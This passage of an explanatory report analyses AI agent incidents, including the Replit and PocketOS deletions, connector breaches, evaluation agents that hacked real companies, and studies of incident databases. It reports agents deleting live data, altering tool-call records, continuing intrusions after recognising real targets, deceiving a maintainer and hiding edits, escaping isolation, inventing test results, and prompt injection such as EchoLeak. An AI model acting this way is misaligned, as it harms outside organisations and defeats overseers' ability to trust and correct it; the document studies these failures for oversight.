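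The user's question also affects the answer. By the time someone asks an agent why it broke a freeze, the context contains the freeze, the damage and often the user's anger, so the agent can quote the rule even if the rule was missing when it acted. The Replit agent's admission that it had violated its instructions therefore did not show whether it had ignored them or no longer had them in its context. The agent also said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A person might describe such a mistake this way, but nobody can check that explanation against anything in the model.

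Some parts of these explanations can be checked, and some of those are wrong. The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback. The PocketOS agent listed a rule about git commands among those it had broken, but a deletion request to Railway is not a git command. The agent had clearly violated the rule's purpose, but not its wording. Its confession could mislead a deployer who wants to repair the instructions, because it suggests that a clear rule failed when the quoted rule did not mention cloud storage.

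An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation becomes much more credible if the session record shows that the agent wrote down the same assumption while working, before it made the request. Without such a record, it is only one of several possible explanations.

Even the session record is reliable only if the agent could not change it. OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and an investigation found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Hua and colleagues cite this as one reason to conclude that an agent's own account is not enough to settle a claim. They propose that the harness record every call and send the user a signed fingerprint of the record as the work proceeds, so that anyone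 can detect later changes.

They tested how much a program could establish from such records. In runs where an agent had broken a rule, the program found at least one violation 63.6% of the time. This rose to 79.8% when the harness also recorded details such as the user's permissions in a structured form. The false alarm rate was about 7% in both versions. Many of the missed violations depended on information that existed only in the conversation. For example, a log can prove that an agent deleted an email, but whether the user had agreed to it may depend on how one reads a chat message.

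A deployer who has the full record can test the cause more directly, as Chen did with his summaries. In the Replit case, an engineer could restore the context from just before the deletion, connect the agent to an imitation database, and run it 50 times with the freeze instruction and 50 times without it. If the agent deleted the data equally often in both conditions, a missing instruction would be an unlikely explanation. The engineer would not need the agent's confession for this test, except perhaps to help choose which conditions to vary.

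Guccione called the case "an access control failure". This conclusion follows from the access the token granted, which Crane and Railway describe in the same way, so it does not depend on the confession.

### Checking the founder and the vendor

Crane knew the damage to his business better than anyone else, but he could see only part of Railway's system. He wrote that the backups were gone, which turned out to be wrong. He was also angry and had contacted lawyers. His post complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, but it also quotes Cooper's reply to him on X ("That 1000% shouldn't be possible").

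Railway's statements also need to be read with care. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI", which puts the fault on the customer's side. His figure of 30 minutes covers only the time after he and Crane connected. Crane had alerted him publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and was still waiting for an answer 30 hours later.

Crane claimed that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab corrected this, saying that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that the right kind had existed but was not obvious. But Abdelwahab listed no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, PocketOS would have needed a token for the production project, and that token could apparently have deleted the volume as well.

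Abdelwahab also writes that Railway's own connector offers agents a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". No vendor can guarantee that. A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can request, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

Press coverage added mistakes. Leib described Cursor as a Railway product, although a different company makes it. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data, but Railway says PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Most of the coverage relies on Crane's post, so several articles repeating the nine-second figure may count as only one source.

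The most reliable facts in such a dispute are those that both sides accept despite their conflicting interests. Crane and Railway agree that the agent found a token with full access, that nobody had told it to delete anything, and that Railway's system carried out the request immediately. Admissions that hurt the speaker also deserve more weight than accusations. Railway admitted that its token page steered customers towards too much access, and Grigorev admitted that he had removed his own safety checks.

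Records from the time would be better evidence than either kind of statement, but, as Hua and colleagues point out, the company facing the complaint often holds them. In the Kiro case, Amazon is best placed to publish the engineer's permission settings, the agent's session record and the log of the deletion, which would resolve most of its dispute with the Financial Times.

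## Case reports of failures in a third party's connector or test environment

Railway had designed its token badly, but the PocketOS agent still chose to use it. In other cases a supplier failed first, and the agent either did nothing wrong or acted on a false description of its environment. A case is evidence about the supplier rather than the agent if the loss would still have happened with a careful employee making the same requests through the same connector.

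### Three connector failures

Drift is a chat agent that Salesloft sells for business websites. It talks to visitors and stores what it learns in its customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, which holds sales and support records. Drift needs a token to access each customer's account, and Salesloft stored those tokens. An attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat-intelligence group dated the copying to 8–18 August 2025 and counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

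The customers relied on Salesloft to guard the tokens but could not see how it did so. Investigators later found that the attacker had been inside Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, before customers could have noticed anything. In August, customers could see the attacker's queries in their own Salesforce records, but the queries came through the Drift connection, which was supposed to make queries, so only details such as their volume could look suspicious.

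The damage spread because one supplier held access tokens for hundreds of customers, and the copied records contained more credentials, since people often paste passwords and tokens into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, found 104 of its tokens in the data taken from its account and replaced them. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens on 20 August, but each customer still had to find and replace any other credentials in its records.

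The attacker sent requests directly with valid tokens, without going through the chat agent, so a better model or a clearer policy would not have prevented the theft.

In June 2025, a fault in a connector made by Asana, a project-management software company, exposed customers' data without any attacker. Asana had launched the MCP connector in May so that customers' agents could read and update their projects. On 4 June it discovered that the fault could show one company's data to connector users at another. It took the connector offline until 17 June. The fault may have affected about 1,000 customers.

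Those customers had trusted Asana to keep their accounts separate. A company whose data leaked would have seen nothing odd in its agent's records, because another company's agent had made the request. The company that received the data might have noticed an unfamiliar project name. But an agent that summarises fifty tasks may include another company's task without showing where it came from. That summary stays wherever the agent saved it, even after Asana repairs the connector.

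The third case involved postmark-mcp, a free connector package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark had not published it. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that fifteen versions had worked normally, but the next one secretly sent the package's author a copy of every email.

Deployers had trusted the package's name and record. They could have found the change by comparing the new code with the old, or by looking for an extra recipient in the email service's delivery records. The agent requested an email to one person and the connector reported success, so it had no sign of the extra recipient. Anyone with automatic updates enabled received the malicious version without deciding to install it. Koi estimated from download counts that about 300 organisations used the package. The package's author later withdrew it from the public registry,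 but this did not remove copies already installed.

Laboratory tests of prompt injection show that a malicious connector can also mislead the model, but this one did not need to. A careful employee would have lost the same data in all three cases. Agents still make such losses more likely in one respect, because deployers give them many standing connections, and each adds a supplier whose mistakes can expose the deployer's data.

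### How a false assumption reached the agent

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers, and some hire outside firms to build the tests. Irregular, an Israeli startup, has built tests for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2026, models from all four companies reached real organisations during Irregular's tests. The developer acts as the deployer here because it puts the agent to work, and Irregular supplies part of the tool chain.

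The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine on a test network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

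In four of the runs, the trouble began when Irregular's engineers gave an invented company the same name as a little-known real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the scenario tested whether a model could help a dishonest employee reach sensitive data at this medium-sized company. The engineers normally check that such a name doesn't belong to a real business, but they missed the website. The mistake would have been harmless on a sealed network, because the agent couldn't have reached the site.

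The network was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew of the fault until July. Irregular also calls the access unintentional, but says some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. Two companies could therefore easily make different assumptions about the same environment unless someone wrote down the setting and checked it.

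Anthropic then passed its assumption on to the model by stating in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the hidden information, although Irregular says the instructions did list the internal addresses of the simulated target. Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching that target, found the real company and attacked it. If the prompt had been true, anything the agent could reach would have been part of the exercise. A realistic website did not prove otherwise, because evaluators deliberately make simulations realistic.

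The agent still had the relevant sentence in its context, so this failure differs from losing an instruction in compaction. The sentence was false, but it came from a principal whose word the agent should normally accept. Keeping the exact text, which protects a rule from compaction, would not have corrected the error.

Monitoring also failed to catch the error. Irregular explains that the logs of a hacking test contain attacks by design, so ordinary security software flags most of what the agent is supposed to do. The real intrusions were rare and usually came late, often after hundreds of turns. This is a weaker excuse for a test meant to be offline, because any outside connection is then a fault, whatever it contains. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the access routes beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

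### When the evidence contradicted the prompt

The false prompt explains why the agents started these attacks, but only partly why some continued. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually noted in its reasoning that the company was real. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of the four runs, and it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

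In a different scenario, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that scans new packages. Mythos 5 used credentials from that company to get further into the company's systems, although it had never set out to attack the company.

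The third model, an internal research version, could not reach its assigned target either. Bouke reports that the target had expired after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one, but stopped when it recognised that the system was unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The false prompt and open connection support this view. AISI's later experiments on Mythos 5 count against it, as do the Opus 4.7 runs, in which the model continued after recognising the truth. Correcting the prompt would therefore have prevented some, but perhaps not all, of the harm.

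Anthropic saw the most suitable behaviour in its newest model but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this. The three models faced different scenarios, so the comparison cannot establish whether the newest model is better or simply had an easier moment to stop.

An agent also needs a way to stop. Bouke describes a January test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. A log that recorded only the result would have shown that the agent kept going, but not that the harness had prevented it from quitting.

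### What Google, Meta and Irregular disclosed

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that one was a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In the other two cases, the model searched the web for the name and found credentials that belonged to other companies. Google says Gemini stopped each time, but Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that it did so only after identifying the service it had entered as real.

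Meta has published much less, but it promised a full retrospective. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* quotes Meta as saying that Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in a third-party service after Irregular made a configuration error. The Information reported that the model also altered the third party's internal systems, but ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta had not confirmed this. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for one of its incidents.

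Irregular maintains that all the disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which arose in a single scenario. But in Anthropic's account, each of its three incidents came from a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several intrusions one incident. The distinction matters for the repair, because a better check of company names would have prevented the attack on the company with the matching name but not the malicious package.

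Irregular's August post also claimed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not commented publicly. Google's case became public in September, when Irregular confirmed that the case was part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. The Record points out that Irregular never gave a total number of incidents, so an outsider could not have spotted the omission.

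The published rates are also hard to use. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's six runs come to about one in 23,500. But both figures include many runs in which the agent may have had no reason to leave the test network. If 1,000 of Anthropic's runs had used the scenario with the matching name, the four intrusions would be one in 250 for that scenario. Neither company has published the run count needed to calculate the actual rate.

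### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so its tests show what can happen when agents are told nothing false about the network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The 21% may therefore partly reflect one agent's influence on others.

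In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

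These agents had not been misled about the internet, but in a number of runs a faulty prompt gave the agent the false impression that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. This explains part of the behaviour, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) or to use the internet only for downloading tools. It had assumed that models with safety training didn't need such instructions.

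Comparison with Irregular's tests suggests that describing the environment accurately is necessary but not enough. AISI's agents overstepped in 8% of runs, a far higher share than in Anthropic's review. All of AISI's runs combined internet access with a hard task, while Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test, so the two percentages do not measure how carefully each organisation worked. AISI later simulated similar conditions for GPT-6 Astra.

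AISI has since decided to require a justification for internet access in each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding network controls, live monitoring and checks that the task can be solved by the intended route. All of these measures apply before or during a run, whereas the existing alarm went off only after data had left.

### Isolation and late discovery

Only some of these cases were escapes, though press reports often use the word for all of them. Irregular's agents used a connection that was already open, and AISI had provided one on purpose. OpenAI's agents did escape before they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that they left an isolated environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software vulnerability. An engineer who had checked every known setting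 could still have missed that route. Open routes are more common and appear in 19 of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined.

Blocking agents' access to a live site may also take more than one attempt. An October 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database describes agents that impersonated employees to request benchmark information during an evaluation involving Epoch AI, a research organisation. In a later, unapproved test, agents got around a redirect and reached Epoch's live site again. Epoch reported that the agents accessed no private information.

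The dates show how differently organisations learned of their agents' actions.

| Case (2026) | Event | How it came to light | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at Irregular | From April | Anthropic's review, 23–24 July | 27 July, though one could not yet be reached | 30 July |
| Gemini at Irregular | May | Irregular told developers in late July | Yes, date unpublished | September |
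| AISI | 25–28 July | Security alert, 28 July | Before publication | 5 August |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI detected it on 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to agents in its own test. Bouke cites OpenAI's account of a precursor on 8 May, when an agent whose task was blocked looked for another route and made an unintended change.

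A developer can't count on the affected company to report an incident. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic began looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it found its own incidents within two days. The evidence had been in its logs since April, but nobody had searched them for this kind of fault.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but its agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, so the people affected had been exposed for up to three days. A general alarm for unusual traffic alerted AISI, which might have learned of the behaviour even later if the agents had used a less conspicuous route.

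An OpenAI agent under evaluation accessed a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took 54 days to detect the access, and the Australian government learned of it 30 days after that. Bouke classifies the causes as an open internet route, an exposed or shared credential and permissions on a live system. The Record reported doubts about claims that the agent had "hacked" the portal, but the delay is a problem whether or not it did, because the portal's operator could not investigate access it did not know about. Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but the next 30 depended on when OpenAI decided to tell the government.

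Google told the three companies and the authorities, but decided against public disclosure because the incidents had not harmed the companies. Private notice lets an affected company change its credentials and examine its records, but it doesn't help other developers look for the same fault, as Anthropic did after reading about OpenAI. A supplier such as Irregular can warn its own customers, but organisations that use other evaluators would learn of the problem only from a public report.

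## What collections of incident reports show

Single cases cannot show which failures recur, so researchers have collected and sorted hundreds of reports. Two of these collections draw on press coverage and public complaints. Two others use developers' own repair records, which include failures the public rarely hears about.

### 695 incidents from two public databases

Wang and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, a similar public list of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. In June 2026 the two lists held 3,754 records, each with a summary and links to press reports. To find records involving agents, the researchers searched for the names of 98 products, the label "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

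They then checked each candidate against its linked reports and removed 255, leaving 695 incidents. Of those removed, 135 did not concern an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

Applying the same tests to 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over showed that 23 (8.2%) belonged in the set. If that share holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all qualifying incidents. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure types seems more complete than the set of incidents.

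The researchers identified 12 failure modes by describing what went wrong in 200 incidents and grouping the descriptions, then revised the groups more than sixteen times. An incident can have several modes. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents to test whether the definitions were clear. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the modes, which is high for this kind of work.

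They also coded autonomy as low (453 incidents) when a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high (242 incidents) when the agent led and people only delegated, approved or observed. The table gives the eight modes most directly related to control, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy (of 453) | High autonomy (of 242) |
|---|---|---|
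| Boundary violation: the agent did or accessed more than the user asked | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Failure undetected: nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Insufficient control: the user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| No timely intervention: the failure was visible, but too late to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Overextended authority: permission given for one purpose spread to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
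| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair: nobody could undo or correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Limited visibility: the user could not see what the agent was doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |

Boundary violations made up the same share of incidents at both levels of autonomy. The largest difference was in failures of timely intervention, where 54 of the 60 incidents occurred at high autonomy. Some agents acted too fast for anyone to respond. In other cases no approval step existed, as when an attacker persuaded a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. Most incidents of overextended authority (28 of 44) also occurred at high autonomy.

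Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. The researchers classed an incident as high autonomy when a person was largely absent, whereas a person who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from the sizes of the differences.

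The total of 695 is also a poor guide to failures of agents that work through tools, because many of the incidents concern chatbots, such as ChatGPT inventing newspaper articles or companion chatbots making unwanted sexual advances. The high-autonomy group is more relevant, but it includes a fatal Tesla crash from 2016 and a design tool that copied Apple's weather app. It also contains clearer examples of delegated work going wrong. In one, an agent was testing what a gym's booking system would let it do when it removed another member, who had never dealt with the agent or its user, from a waiting list. The agent could not restore the member's place.

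High agreement between coders doesn't make the underlying reports accurate, because two careful coders who read the same mistaken article will code it the same way. Wang and colleagues accept the disputed claim that Kiro bypassed a two-person sign-off, give the uncertain count of more than 200 deleted OpenClaw emails as fact, and describe PocketOS's backups as deleted although Railway recovered the data.

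### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues studied a narrower problem, coding agents that misused their access to files, between February 2024 and March 2026. They left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, and counted each event once. Most of their 290 reports came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government list of software vulnerabilities.

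Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. This is reasonable for a large collection, but their description of the method includes no agreement score like the one Wang and colleagues published.

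They traced the causes to the model, the harness and the user who reviews requests. One report can appear in several rows of the table.

| Source of the failure | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | Wrong action, such as pursuing a different goal | 130 |
| | Did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness (218) | A guardrail failed | 147 |
| | Fixed rules did not suit the task | 130 |
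| User review (105) | Actions approved automatically | 80 |
| | Approval prompt did not show the effects | 31 |

In 28 of the 56 reports of instructions not followed, compaction had removed the instruction from the context. The most common guardrail failure, in 77 reports, was a loophole in the harness. A harness may refuse to open a protected file with its own reading tool, yet let the agent run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that displays the same file. Harnesses try to close this loophole by blocking dangerous commands, but an agent can delete a file in many ways, and the list of blocked commands may not cover them all.

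The overlaps are informative because one failure often leads to another. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection was too rigid for an ordinary job, but it would have blocked the model's later mistake. Counting only one cause per report would hide that sequence.

In 80 reports, or 28% of the collection, the user had let the agent act without asking. This does not show that automatic approval makes losses more likely, because the collection contains no ordinary sessions for comparison. If users also approve everything automatically in 28% of ordinary sessions, the practice would appear in this many reports even if it made no difference. If they do so in only 5% of ordinary sessions, it would look dangerous.

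Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, with the user losing everything in 23% and part of the work in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. These percentages combine confirmed incidents with demonstrated attacks. They probably overstate the danger of a typical mistake, because a programmer who restores a file with one command has little reason to write a report. Even so, 40% is high enough to make a separate backup worthwhile for anyone who lets an agent edit files.

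In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing was wrong in 68% of cases, apologised in 21%, and made false claims, such as invented test results, in 11%. A deployer who waits for the agent to report damage will therefore miss most of it.

### Faults that developers found and fixed

Public complaints mostly describe visible damage. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied the software faults behind agents' behaviour in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, using the repair records of 40 popular open-source agent projects. They collected 13,602 closed problem reports and accepted code changes, and drew a random sample of 385 faults, with each kind of project represented in proportion.

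Two researchers choosing the projects first judged separately which ones were about agents, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.32). After they settled on clearer criteria, kappa rose to 0.83 in a second round. Any count of "agent failures" depends on how the study defines an agent project, and definitions differ between studies.

Mismatched data formats were the most common root cause, behind 101 of the 361 faults in the study's table of causes. For instance, a program might crash because one component returns an empty value where the next expects a pair of numbers. Changes in outside software that the project relied on caused another 79. In the study's table of symptoms, only 24 faults appeared as odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role.

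These numbers describe what developers repair, and a crash is usually easier to repair than a model's poor judgement. Most of the faults (234 of 385) also came from frameworks for building agents, not from businesses that use agents. The researchers surveyed 145 developers, and 84% said the resulting list of fault types covered the faults they had met. That supports using the list as a checklist for building an agent, but a shop would also need to consider payments, customers and staff.

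In 29 cases, software lost or obscured an error message passing between components, a fault that matters directly for oversight. Shah and colleagues describe a database program that failed to report errors during a deletion. If the lamp shop's connector failed to report refund errors, the agent could tell a customer that her money was on its way when the payment had failed, and the shop would have no record of the error to investigate.

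### Failures that stayed silent

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed such errors through one working system over eight weeks. The system is a personal assistant built on OpenClaw that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends messages and daily digests to Wu, who owns and operates it. Wu wrote a postmortem (a detailed account of causes) for each of 22 failures that had continued for a time while every automatic check reported no problem.

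The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The shortest began when the agent saved a note that it had finished a task and happened to choose a filename that the harness reserved for control instructions. If that file contained any text, the model was instructed to reply with a standard acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. Another program removed these acknowledgements before sending messages, so the owner received no replies for 13 hours.

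The longest incident was a backup that never ran. The operating system had blocked the scheduled job from reaching the external disk. It also blocked the tools Wu used to diagnose the fault, so they returned empty results, which suggested that nothing was wrong. A deployer who sees an empty log should therefore check whether the logging program had permission to read what it was supposed to record.

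In four of the 22 failures, the system turned an error into a believable false message. In one case, a nightly job used a model to pick out findings from the owner's notes. A malformed character in one note caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake put the error message where the next step expected findings. A second model call then looked for a pattern in these "findings" and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis". The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest, so checking only whether a digest arrived would not have revealed the problem.

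The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks, but people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance, though they might have given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards blocked 13 of the 15 from happening again in a similar form.

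Wu's record excludes failures that the tests caught at once, so it makes the tests look less effective than they were. Claude, an AI model, helped build the system, write the postmortems and draft the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification. The 70% figure may also reflect an owner who reads every message closely. The 22 cases still show that failures can last for weeks in a system with thousands of passing tests, and that a collection based on complaints would probably contain none of them.

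### Where the results agree and conflict

All four studies attribute much of the trouble to causes outside the model. Zhong and colleagues attribute failures to the harness in more reports than to the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that how a deployer sets up an agent determines what people can see, stop and undo. Shah and colleagues find faults where components exchange data, and the longest failures in Wu's study arose between parts that each worked correctly.

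This agreement is weaker than it looks, because each method favours that result. Developers can repair a harness by changing its code, so a collection of accepted code changes will contain many such repairs. Zhong and colleagues proposed a new kind of filesystem as the remedy, which gave them a reason to look closely at what harnesses lack. The result is still plausible, since it also fits the case reports, where excess permission was the easiest failure to establish. But a deployer can't use the counts to decide whether to spend more on a better model or on a stricter harness.

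The schemes' categories do not match, so each scheme would describe a different part of the lamp shop's mistaken £120 refund, which followed from a faulty summary and an uninformative approval prompt.

| Study | What the categories describe | How it would probably classify the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | What people could know, stop or undo | Boundary violation |
| Zhong and colleagues | Whether the model, harness or user failed | Evicted instruction and uninformative approval |
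| Shah and colleagues | The faulty component, symptom and root cause | A context-handling fault, if a developer had fixed it |
| Wu | How the error escaped notice | Outside the set unless the error went unnoticed for a time |

Some labels also depend on a debatable choice. Zhong and colleagues count evicted instructions as a failure of the model, although they say that a better model alone could not solve the problem. A researcher who assigned compaction to the harness would remove up to 28 reports from the model's total, even though the evidence would be the same.

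The collections also disagree about permissions. Shah and colleagues attribute only five faults to credentials, whereas Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents of overextended authority. Most of the five involve credentials that were missing or did not work, which causes an error that developers notice. A key that allows too much causes no error, so the agent completes its task, nobody files a report, and the problem appears only when the agent uses the extra access.

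The figures for recovery look even further apart. Wang and colleagues list "no effective repair" in 6% of their incidents, while Zhong and colleagues call 40% of cases unrecoverable. The 6% is a share of all incidents, including many chatbot conversations with nothing to restore, and it counts a failed repair only where the sources describe one. The 40% is a share of cases involving damaged or leaked files, excluding those whose outcome is unknown. Neither is an estimate of how often a deployer will be unable to undo an agent's action.

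### Why these counts are not rates

A rate requires a denominator, the number of times something could have gone wrong. A collection of incidents usually supplies only the numerator, and an incomplete one. The expected number of reports of a given failure is roughly

N = S × p × d × r,

where S is the number of sessions, p is the chance of the failure in a session, d is the chance that someone notices it, and r is the chance that a noticed failure is published and collected. Researchers can count N. A deployer wants to know p, but N could be large because agents fail often, because many people use them, or because one kind of failure makes a good story.

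Two kinds of failure can appear equally often in a database even when one is 100 times as common as the other. For example, 50 reports of deleted files and 50 of wrong refunds would represent about 1,000 deletions and 100,000 wrong refunds if the database captured one deletion in 20 but only one wrong refund in 2,000.

In the collection of Zhong and colleagues, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, while every failure in Wu's collection went unnoticed at first. This may reflect how the cases were selected rather than any difference in how the agents behaved, since people complain publicly about damage they have seen, and Wu chose failures that nobody had seen at first.

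Wang and colleagues warn that public databases may over-represent severe cases, consumer products and stories from the English-language press, while companies that catch failures internally seldom announce them. Self-reported cases are also biased, since users may blame the agent for their own bad instructions and vendors may blame users for bad default settings.

The same problem affects comparisons between products and years. Zhong and colleagues collected 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub's Copilot. These counts give no reason to think either product is safer, because the number of sessions for each is unknown and their users may differ in how readily they report faults. A rise in reports from one year to the next could come entirely from wider use.

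Researchers can calculate a failure rate by examining every run, including those nobody complained about. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks on two collections of security tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, or about one for every six runs. An agent doing other work, such as handling a shop's refunds, might do much better or worse.

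A deployer can do the same on a small scale. The lamp shop could pick 200 past refunds at random each month and have an employee compare each with the customer's message and the policy. If three were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 1.5%, with a plausible range from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The shop would learn more about its own agent from this check than from any public database, because the sample includes errors that no customer would report, such as a refund that was too generous. Wu adopted a looser version, a weekly half hour of reading the system's output as an ordinary user would.

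Incident collections can still help a deployer decide what to test. The 28 reports of evicted instructions show that the problem reaches real users, although they don't measure how often it occurs. Before launch, a deployer can also go through the 12 failure modes and ask, for each, what a person would see, how much time they would have to act, and whether anyone could reverse the result.

### What investigators need and public records lack

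Entries in public databases also rarely contain enough information to establish a cause, and better counting would not fix that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need, drawing on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. It divides possible causes into three groups, each requiring different evidence: how developers built the system, the conditions in which it ran, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted.

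The most useful record is a full activity log, which should include the system's standing instructions, the user's messages, outside material such as web pages, the model's working text, and every action. It should also cover the harness, because a filter or a program that shortens text may have changed what the model received. An investigator of the Replit deletion could use such a log to check whether the freeze instruction was still in the context, which they couldn't determine from a press summary.

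An investigator also needs a list of recent changes to the system and, to run the same situation again, the exact model version and settings. For each tool, Ezell and colleagues want a record of what it allowed, how the agent gained access to it, any errors it returned, and its state before and after the agent used it. In the lamp-shop example, these records would show whether the first refund had already gone through when the agent sent the second.

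EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers found and Microsoft repaired, shows how public accounts can leave the cause of a failure unclear. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Public accounts describe this sequence but omit the details of the filters and the text the model generated as it worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. A mistake of that kind would call for a clearer separation between instructions and data, while knowing compliance would point to a fault in the model's training.

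Even in a complete log, the model's working text does not always reflect the process that produced its action, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. Logs also contain private messages, passwords and trade secrets, so the researchers propose that public reports include an edited version while the developer or deployer keeps the full record for investigators.

The public databases also lack simpler facts. Wang and colleagues found that neither of their sources records the agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it had taken since a person last intervened, whether an approval step existed, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. Wu would add how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. A deployer could record all of these without publishing any customer's messages.

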